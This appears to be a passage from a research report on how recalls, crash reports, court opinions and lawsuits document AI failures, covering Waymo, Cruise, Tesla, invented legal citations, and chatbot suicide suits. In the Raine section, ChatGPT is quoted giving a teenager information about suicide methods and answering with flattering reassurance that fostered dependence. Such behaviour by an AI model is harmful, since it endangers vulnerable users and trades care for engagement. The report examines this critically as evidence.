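These questions suit physical parts better than software. A carmaker might recall 50,000 cars because a supplier made some brackets badly, and estimate that 2% of the cars have a bad one. A software flaw is in every car that runs that software, so Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered 100% in its 2025 recall reports on passing school buses and on hitting gates and chains, both described below. That figure includes every car with the flawed software, whether or not it made the error. Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated them when it filed, so they did not go back to a workshop.

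### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a bus and then driven on too early. Its report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains how this happened:

1. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles.
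2. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way.
4. It then drove past the flashing lights to stop blocking the bus.

The old feature had not caused this behaviour before the new predictions were added. For a safety researcher, that is more useful than the number of vehicles, because it suggests retesting old rules after a change elsewhere in the system. Waymo described a similar conflict between priorities in a 2026 recall over freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars could enter the zones at speed because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", had failed to recognise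 the zone, or both.

Waymo left the "cause" field blank in both reports and put its explanation under the description of the defect, so a researcher who extracted only the cause field would miss the explanation.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when its monitoring recorded a car slowing to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeding. In October its engineers noticed that such events had become more common and found the cause. The company sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

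Waymo's chronology doesn't mention the government, though NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October, after what NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) calls "a media report of one incident". Waymo's dates may all be correct, but anyone who read only its report would think the company had found and fixed the problem without outside pressure.

### Whether the fix worked

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board investigates accidents and recommends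 changes but does not regulate carmakers.

The outcome was the same as before the recall, but the cause was different. In the autumn the software had decided to clear the way for the bus, whereas in January a person gave it a wrong answer. The software also contributed, because it needed a person's help with a bus that had its lights flashing and two stop arms out. Recording both events in a dataset as "passed a stopped school bus" would suggest that the original defect had come back, which this incident does not show.

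In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's recall fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined why the fix did not end the school bus violations.

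The number of violations is also uncertain. Austin's school district documented 19 and Atlanta's public schools documented 6. Waymo's count of 12 citations includes only those it linked to the recalled behaviour, up to mid-November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked its own total as confidential, and it quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

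### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's main reporting rule for self-driving systems, the Standing General Order, covers only crashes, so Waymo did not have to report a car that passed a school bus without hitting anything. The agency introduced the rule in 2021, and the current version took effect in June 2025.

The order separates two kinds of system. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a person must supervise it throughout. For either kind, a crash counts only if the system was in use at some point in the 30 seconds before the impact or during the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

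| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | 15th of the next month, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

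The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* PE26001. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

Earlier versions of the order had no $1,000 threshold and also covered Level 2 crashes in which the only serious result was that a vehicle had to be towed. A fall in reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

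The order worked better for collisions with gates and chains. Waymo's crash reports were among the evidence that led to NHTSA's *Investigation* PE24016 in May 2024. The agency first cited seven collisions, and Waymo later told it about nine more, none of which injured anyone. Waymo finished updating its 1,212 cars in December 2024 but did not file the recall until May 2025. Its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) is much less detailed than the one about school buses. Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the barrier, a description broad enough to fit nearly any collision between a self-driving car and a gate.

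In spring 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to broaden the order, including to cover near misses. The agency refused because of the extra work for companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It also rejected independent checks of the reports, saying the checks would delay them. Drafters of proposed AI incident reporting laws also have to decide how broad the requirements should be, including whether to cover near misses, and whether to require independent checks.

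Companies must report alleged crashes before verifying them, even if their only source is a lawsuit or a news story. A crash report is therefore not necessarily an admission, and one that repeats a plaintiff's complaint does not corroborate it.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret. It also pointed out that a company can report only what it knows. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise driver assistance from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when NTSB investigators contacted the company a month after that crash.

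### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day and filed a second report about ten days after the crash, but neither report mentioned the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. Staff had planned to let a video show what happened. Connection problems disrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the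 dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and in that report it did explain the software's mistake. The penalties came later:

- Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator.
- It paid NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports, about 1% of the current maximum for a related series of violations.
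- It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise's later admission is stronger evidence because the company made it to prosecutors and against its own interest, although a company may concede a point to avoid a trial. The fines were small for General Motors. Losing the permits did far more damage, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

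Cruise reported the crash, which it could hardly have hidden because police and an ambulance were at the scene, but left out what the software did next. The best evidence of that was in Cruise's own records. Mandatory reports are therefore good evidence that a crash happened but weaker evidence of how the system behaved. The narrative is the hardest part of a report for outsiders to check, and it is one of the three fields that a company can ask to keep secret. The omission came to light when several agencies were paying unusually close attention, so similar omissions about less prominent crashes could easily have gone unnoticed.

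### Tesla

Tesla's cars are harder to monitor because their owners drive them and supervise the software. In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It reported that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed. Only about 18% of US crashes reported to the police involve an airbag deployment. In August 2025, the agency opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports, many of which had arrived several months or more after the crash. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

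The Autopilot investigation led Tesla to recall about two million cars in December 2023. In its recall report, Tesla wrote that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, but that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. A recall report is therefore not always a full admission. Tesla added more warnings through a software update. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened a query into whether it was adequate. The parties in the Benavides trial also disputed how far the driver or Tesla was to blame.

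In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas that can use the more advanced system the company sells as Full Self-Driving. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that ran red lights or moved into the wrong lane, and only 14 involved crashes. As with Waymo and the school buses, an investigator who relied on crash reports alone would have missed most of the evidence, much of which came from complaints by Tesla owners.

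### Compared with a risk factor

Alphabet, as Waymo's parent, also warns its investors about AI in its 10-K. A typical risk factor of that kind answers few of the questions on the recall form:

| Field | Waymo's school bus recall | Typical AI risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| System | Driverless software released from 20 August 2025, up to the 5 November release | "AI" or "our products" |
| Failure | Car drives on while a school bus still has its signals on | Systems "may" make errors |
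| Scale | 3,067 vehicles | None |
| Known events | 12 citations, no collisions | Usually none |
| Discovery | Dated chronology, without the NHTSA investigation | None |
| Remedy | What changed, and when the cars received it | Safeguards "may" fail |
| Cost to the company | None | Lawsuits, regulation, damage to reputation |

The risk factor is more informative only in the last row of the table. Tesla's warning that its cars "have been involved" in deadly accidents is unusually frank for a 10-K, but it would fill in little more of the table.

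### Why counts need miles

NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its counts are not adjusted for either. A company that reports more crashes can therefore have a lower crash rate. For example, 40 crashes over 80 million miles is a quarter of the rate of 10 crashes over 5 million miles. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates.

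Mileage also changes what the school bus figures mean. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* PE25013. Suppose they kept to that pace and NHTSA counted 25 incidents between mid-September 2025 and mid-March 2026. The incident numbers here are invented because the real ones are confidential.

| | Before the fix (9 weeks) | After the fix (17 weeks) |
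|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 18 million | 34 million |
| Incidents, first version | 10 | 15 |
| Rate per million miles | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Incidents, second version | 5 | 20 |
| Rate per million miles | 0.28 | 0.59 |

In both versions, most of the incidents come after the fix, but the incident rate falls by about a fifth in the first and more than doubles in the second. NHTSA's statement that a majority came after the fix is consistent with both, so it can't show whether the update helped.

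Miles are also not an ideal denominator here, because robotaxis don't meet school buses at midnight or in the summer holidays. The number of stopped school buses the cars encountered would be better, and Waymo could probably estimate it from its logs. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That compares rates for a different kind of event. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company included neither that rate nor its own in the report.

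## What published court rulings cover

A judge writes an opinion only when someone brings a claim that the law recognises and the case lasts long enough to need a written decision. By contrast, Waymo had to file a recall report about school buses even though its cars had hit nobody. Nearly four in five US federal opinions in which AI matters are about intellectual property, misleading claims, or people using AI in the lawsuit itself.

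### What 559 federal opinions are about

For *Visible to the Court* (2026), Yu and Hutson searched GovInfo, the US government's archive of official documents, for federal court opinions containing "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". They ran the last search on 25 April 2026 and kept the 727 opinions with a keyword in the first ten pages. One researcher read each opinion and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026. The number of AI-related cases has more than doubled since 2023.

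The team identified seven types of dispute by reading five batches of ten opinions, then used GPT-5, a language model, to label the rest. In a random sample of 50 opinions, the human and model labels agreed closely (kappa 0.86). But a sample that size would contain only about two opinions on discrimination, so the check gives little evidence of how reliably the model recognised those.

| Type of dispute | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share of the 342 not about AI in legal proceedings |
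|---|---|---|---|
| AI used in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Discrimination | 22 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Competition | 18 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The paper's table has different percentages because it uses a total of 469. That total would be right if there were 127 opinions about AI in legal proceedings, so someone may have swapped the first two digits of 217. The counts in the paper's text add up to 559, so they are safer to use.

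Most of these opinions do not describe an AI failure. An author who sues over the copying of books to train a model does not have to show that the model made an error. In 57 of the 135 intellectual property opinions, one owner of an AI system was suing another. The consumer protection opinions include many AI washing cases, some brought by the SEC and the FTC. Even the opinions on legal proceedings include routine orders that bar lawyers from uploading confidential documents to public AI tools.

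The harmful conduct category is mixed, although its name sounds closest to what a safety researcher wants. In one case, VoterLabs alleges that other firms used its AI service without paying. In another, passengers are suing Uber over sexual assaults, and the opinion concerns a machine-learning model that flagged a ride as high-risk before an assault. If, as alleged, Uber neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger, the model was right and the company failed to act on its output.

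The opinions also give little technical detail. In 136 of the 342, about 40%, the judge did not explain what kind of AI was involved. In one patent opinion, the only description is "AI-enabled dash cameras". Yu and Hutson don't report how many of the opinions followed a trial. Many probably decide only whether to dismiss a case, so it would be a mistake to treat the facts in all 559 opinions as proven.

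### Why discrimination looks rare

Yu and Hutson compared the court opinions they studied with the AI Incident Database as of 16 March 2026. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up 14.9% of incidents (147 of about 988), but Yu and Hutson put discrimination at 4.7% of opinions. The share is 3.9% of all 559 opinions and 6.4% of the 342 that don't concern AI-written court papers. The 342 are a fairer basis for comparison because the number of people who file such papers is unrelated to how often victims of discrimination sue.

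Intellectual property opinions still distort the comparison. They make up almost 40% of the 342 opinions, while the nearest category in the incident data contains two incidents. Excluding the opinions on intellectual property and competition leaves 189, of which 11.6% concern discrimination. About seven more discrimination opinions would close the gap with the AIID. Much of the apparent shortage of discrimination opinions therefore comes from counting lawsuits between companies over intellectual property.

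The shares don't show that people harmed by biased AI can easily get a ruling, because a share falls whenever another kind of dispute becomes more common. The units also differ, since one lawsuit can produce several opinions, whereas the AIID groups all reports of an event into one incident. A better test would be to check how many of the 147 incidents led to a lawsuit, and how many of those lawsuits led to an opinion.

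In the same study, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" made up 26.4% of incidents but had no clear counterpart among the opinions. The main reason is probably that the incident categories describe what went wrong, while legal categories describe the claim. Nobody can sue for "system failure" as such. A customer whose AI accounting software gets the sums wrong might sue for negligence, breach of contract or false advertising, and the same fault would be classified differently each time. Some system failures are therefore scattered among the 559 opinions, and finding them would require rereading the opinions. A single coder matched the two sets of categories, so other researchers might match them differently.

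### What the law and the search terms leave out

The search favours companies that advertise their products as AI. Yu and Hutson acknowledge that it misses opinions in which the judge refers only to "the algorithm" or "the automated system". This could easily exclude cases about benefits, credit or policing, where agencies and companies used scoring systems long before they called them AI. The collection also leaves out state courts, where people file the vast majority of US cases, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

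Legal doctrine can end a case before anyone examines the AI system. In *Force v. Facebook*, relatives of people killed or injured in terrorist attacks argued that Facebook's algorithms had recommended the attackers' propaganda to users. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the claims were blocked by Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. The court did not decide whether the recommendations had contributed to the attacks. Other cases end because the customer had agreed to arbitration, which is private and usually leaves no public ruling.

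Negligence law generally requires an actual injury, so nobody had grounds for an ordinary negligence suit over the Waymo cars that passed school buses. The AIID accepts near misses, but they will rarely appear in court opinions.

A law that makes damages easy to win has the opposite effect. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their face scans without consent, and they can recover $1,000 or more without proving any further harm. In Yu and Hutson's data, 23 of the 25 opinions about biometric systems involve privacy. A researcher who relied on these opinions would learn mostly about face scans taken without permission, and very little about wrong matches like the ones at Rite Aid.

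Whether plaintiffs must prove intent to discriminate depends on which law applies. Yu and Hutson argue that discrimination claims are hard to win partly because plaintiffs often have to prove intent, which is difficult when a decision comes from an opaque system. That is right for claims under the Constitution, but federal employment law also bans some practices because of their unequal effects, whatever the employer intended. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, has gone forward on that basis.

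### Invented citations

Courts record AI-fabricated case citations much better than other AI failures, because the fabrications appear in documents filed with them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury case against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

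Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects rulings of this kind from around the world. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A case normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. An accusation from the other side is usually not enough. The total includes warnings and orders that only require a lawyer to explain, so it isn't a count of punishments.

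Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted who was responsible in the 1,492 US entries that the database held on 12 October:

| Who relied on the invented material | US entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses | About 20 | 1% |

Lawyers make this mistake too. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries. Where an entry gives a dollar figure, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000.

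In most of the lawyer entries, nobody established which AI tool was responsible. The field for the tool is marked "Implied" in 321 of them and "Unidentified" in 145. ChatGPT or another GPT model appears in about 57, but this doesn't show that it is less reliable than its rivals, since it may have more users. Roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold specifically to lawyers. These products look up real cases before answering, which reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, though newer versions may do better.

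Because of these gaps, the facts in a single ruling can differ in certainty. It is about as certain as anything in a court record that a cited case doesn't exist, but the judge often infers from the style of the error that an AI system invented it. The inference is usually a good one, because people seldom make up several cases complete with quotations. Lawyers do offer other explanations, though. One blamed viruses and malware on his computer, and the court fined him $1,500.

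### Why courts catch this failure

A legal citation points to one particular document, usually by volume and page, so anyone with access to a legal database can look for it. The opposing lawyer has good reason to check, and judges and their clerks read the cited cases anyway to decide the dispute. If a citation is invented, the false statement is in writing, signed by a named person, and the judge who discovers it can put that on the public record in a published order.

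A patient who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never learn that the advice was wrong, and no opponent is paid to check it.

Science offers a closer comparison, because researchers cite sources as lawyers do. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 references from 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. The number isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's, since one court decision may involve several false citations and scientists publish very many references. But Yin searched the papers directly, while Charlotin can count an error only after a judge finds it. A similar audit of court filings would be feasible, since Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, already offers software that checks citations against a collection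 of more than 18 million.

Opposing lawyers do not always catch citations invented by AI. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a 2025 case in Utah, the other side showed that a cited decision existed only in ChatGPT's output. In other cases the opposing lawyers noticed nothing until the court raised the problem, and a Minneapolis court complained that judges should not be "the last line of defense", according to ABA Journal.

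Judges and arbitrators also miss invented authorities. Charlotin attributes the invented cases in *Payne v. State* to both a prosecutor and a trial judge, whose order the Georgia Supreme Court vacated in May 2026. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Both failures came to light because someone could appeal or challenge the decision, which many people can't afford to do.

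Errors about real cases are harder to catch than invented cases. Software can show within seconds that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to check whether it supports the argument. Of the 50 most recent entries in a copy of the database that Charlotin published in early May 2026, 42 record at least one invented item and 15 record a misrepresented source. Only one records a misrepresentation and nothing else. AI systems surely misdescribe real cases more often than that, but judges probably find these errors mainly when an invented case has made them suspicious and they read the rest of the brief more carefully.

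### Are invented citations becoming less common?

Charlotin's count for 2026 fell from 462 decisions in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count was 117 so far when Robert wrote. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. In February, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had written that the problem "shows no sign of abating" (Fifth Circuit (2026)).

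The fall may shrink as Charlotin adds more decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database held an estimated 712 at the end of December 2025. The four figures for 2026 account for 1,390 of the 2,334 decisions now counted, which leaves 944 from before 2026. Charlotin must therefore have added more than 200 older decisions after 2025 ended. If the third quarter of 2026 gains 60 late entries, it will match the second quarter.

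Other evidence favours Charlotin's explanation. AI use in litigation has become very common. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties. If far more people are using AI and the number of detected fabrications is flat, the rate per AI-written document has probably dropped.

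But models can invent fewer cases and still make other errors. Hicks describes tests in which the strongest models wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that another court had set aside. A brief can have these faults even if every case it cites is real. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining mistakes may be ones that courts do not record.

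Changes in how courts check citations could also affect the number of cases found. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider whether courts should use software to verify citations. A court that did this would find more citations to invented cases in its first month even if nobody had become more careless. Differences between countries need similar caution, since two thirds of the October entries came from the US partly because its court records are easier to search. A separate British list had reached 100 cases by October 2026, including suspected ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

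Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". That seems a fair description of the cases courts have caught, but it is weaker evidence of how many they missed.

### What a chatbot told an airline passenger

Some rulings establish exactly what an AI system wrongly told someone outside court. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare if they applied "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip.

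Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and was turned down. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal disagreed, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees.

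Moffatt v. Air Canada is a small case for AI litigation, but its evidence is better than that of many larger ones. Moffatt had saved a screenshot, so the tribunal did not have to rely on anyone's memory of the conversation. An Air Canada employee had also admitted in an email that the chatbot used "misleading words". Because the tribunal heard both sides and made a finding, the chatbot's wrong answer is better established than errors alleged in unproved complaints.

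The ruling does not cover why the chatbot was wrong or how many other passengers saw the same answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the software. The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the chatbot may have repeated a sentence that an employee had written, although people often cite the case as an early hallucination by generative AI. A careful researcher would record the false statement as a finding and the type of system as unknown.

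### Databases of AI lawsuits

A search of published court opinions misses every lawsuit that settles before a judge writes one. *DAIL*, by Fattah, Qu and colleagues, describes George Washington University's Database of AI Litigation, which follows cases from the complaint onward, whether or not they lead to a published decision. Law students and a professor maintain the database. It covers hiring, credit and criminal sentencing algorithms as well as crashes of self-driving cars, so it can include cases in which nobody used the words "artificial intelligence".

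The editors also include some cases about statistics or data protection that may not involve AI, because those cases could matter to AI projects. They leave out patent suits over AI technology, which form a large part of Yu and Hutson's intellectual property group. The database's count of lawsuits will therefore differ from Yu and Hutson's count of opinions, even for the same courts and years.

Armilla, a company that sells insurance against AI failures, keeps a database of US lawsuits and enforcement actions. It records the type of system, the industry, the legal theory and the outcome, which is close to what a safety researcher would want. Armilla's *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025) reports 189 matters since 2012, but elsewhere mentions an analysis of 200 cases from the same database. Only selected partners can access the database, so outsiders cannot easily find out why the numbers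 differ.

Armilla sells AI insurance, which its paper recommends, so it has a commercial reason to make AI lawsuits look frequent and expensive. The paper describes a "sustained surge" in litigation, but it lists 14 new filings for 2025 by mid-October, which is about the yearly average since 2012, when its count of 189 matters begins. Its graph of rising filings stops at 2024. New cases may take time to enter the database, so the 2025 figure neither supports nor disproves the surge. Armilla has good reason to keep accurate records for its own use, because an insurer that misjudges how often AI fails will lose money, but that reason applies less to a paper written to attract customers.

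| Collection | What one entry is | How it gets in | Notable omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Hutson | A US federal opinion | Keyword in the first ten pages, then a researcher's judgment | State courts |
| Charlotin | A decision from any country | A court finds or implies reliance on invented material | Errors that no court noticed |
| Fattah and colleagues | A lawsuit | The editors learn of a complaint | Patent suits over AI technology |
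| Armilla | A US lawsuit or enforcement action | The company adds it | Cases outside the US |

These choices greatly affect the share of cases that involve hallucinations. Armilla classed 5% of the cases it examined, or about ten, as hallucinations or misrepresentations. By then, Charlotin had found hundreds of decisions involving hallucinations. Armilla focuses mainly on companies that might be sued over their AI systems, while most of Charlotin's entries involve someone who used a chatbot to prepare a case that was not about AI.

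Armilla also reports that more than half of the cases it analysed included allegations of poor model testing or deceptive claims about performance. These allegations indicate what plaintiffs think they can prove. To use them as evidence about the models, someone would have to follow each case to its outcome and record which allegations survived.

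## What complaints allege about chatbots and automated decisions

Complaints contain some of the longest public accounts of AI failures, although plaintiffs' lawyers usually write them before they can see inside the defendant's systems. The detail helps a case survive a motion to dismiss. At that stage the judge takes the alleged facts as given, and a federal complaint must include enough of them to make the claim plausible, not merely possible.

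Lawyers writing a complaint don't have to include facts that help the other side, and they can pick twenty messages out of thousands. US law largely protects them from defamation suits over what they write in court papers, and generally protects reporters who repeat it accurately. An allegation can therefore reach a large audience before anyone has answered it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his devices, found months of conversations with ChatGPT, and sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC in October, alleges that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, then confided in it, and eventually discussed suicide with it over several months. The complaint quotes replies in which ChatGPT gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a letter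 to his parents. After he said he was close only to his brother and ChatGPT, the chatbot allegedly answered that it was "still here. Still listening. Still your friend."

These quotations are the best evidence in the complaint. They are exact, many have dates, and OpenAI has its own copy of the conversations, so it could easily expose a misquotation. But they can't show how typical they were of everything ChatGPT told him.

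The lawyers also give counts:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 scored above 90%.
- The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- The last photograph he uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

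More than half of the flagged messages (196 of 377) scored 50% or less, so the system flagged most of them with low confidence. The weekly rise is cause for alarm about one boy, but it does not show that his conversations were turning more often to self-harm. According to the complaint, his use of ChatGPT grew at a similar rate, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide would include any replies that urged him to call a suicide prevention line.

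It is also unclear who produced the scores. The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's messages "in real-time", but in the paragraph with the counts they do not explain how they got the numbers. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run the conversations through it after his death. The scores would then show what the tool could detect, but not whether OpenAI ran it on these chats while he was alive and ignored 377 warnings. Either way, the 0% score is useful to a safety researcher because it suggests that the tool missed an image the family considers plainly alarming.

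To show that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, flattered its users, the complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that it "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." But OpenAI was describing an update it released on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died. The earlier versions he used may well have had the same fault.

The claims about OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT are easier to check, because OpenAI publishes the rules and anyone can compare the versions. The complaint alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse discussions of self-harm with one never to "change or quit the conversation", and that in February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. The lawyers' claim that OpenAI made the changes to keep users engaged is an inference about motive. The family makes such claims "upon information and belief", the standard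 phrase for allegations without first-hand knowledge.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and people he trusted more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI also argued that he had misused ChatGPT because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, according to TechSpot.

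OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context", but did not call the quotations false. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

| Question | The Raine family | OpenAI | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
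| Did Adam discuss suicide with ChatGPT? | Yes, with long quotations | Yes, against its terms of use | Yes |
| Did his suicidal thoughts begin before he used it? | Quotes him dating them to about age 11 | Yes, by several years | Yes |
| Did ChatGPT direct him to help? | It expressed concern, then kept discussing the subject | Yes, more than 100 times | Partly |
| Did ChatGPT cause his death? | Yes | No | No |

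The disagreement about whether ChatGPT directed him to help is smaller than it looks, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation that prompted the recommendation. Reading the full transcripts could settle how often ChatGPT directed him to help, but even frequent good advice would not excuse its worst replies.

Both sides agree that ChatGPT had repeated conversations about suicide with a 16-year-old, and the quoted replies are very probably authentic. That is enough evidence to study how the model behaved. It is much harder to establish whether that behaviour caused his death, and a transcript alone is not enough to do so.

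### Garcia and the suits that followed

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character.

Teaching slides from George Mason University (2026) quote Character.AI's arguments that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech and that product liability law does not cover a service. Little of its defence concerned what the chatbot had told Garcia's son. In May 2025 the judge rejected the free speech argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. The ruling mattered a great deal to later plaintiffs, but the judge assumed Garcia's allegations were true without testing them.

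Garcia's allegations about the chatbot remain untested. In January 2026 the parties announced a "mediated settlement in principle", along with settlements of similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas (Dawn quotes the filing). They did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

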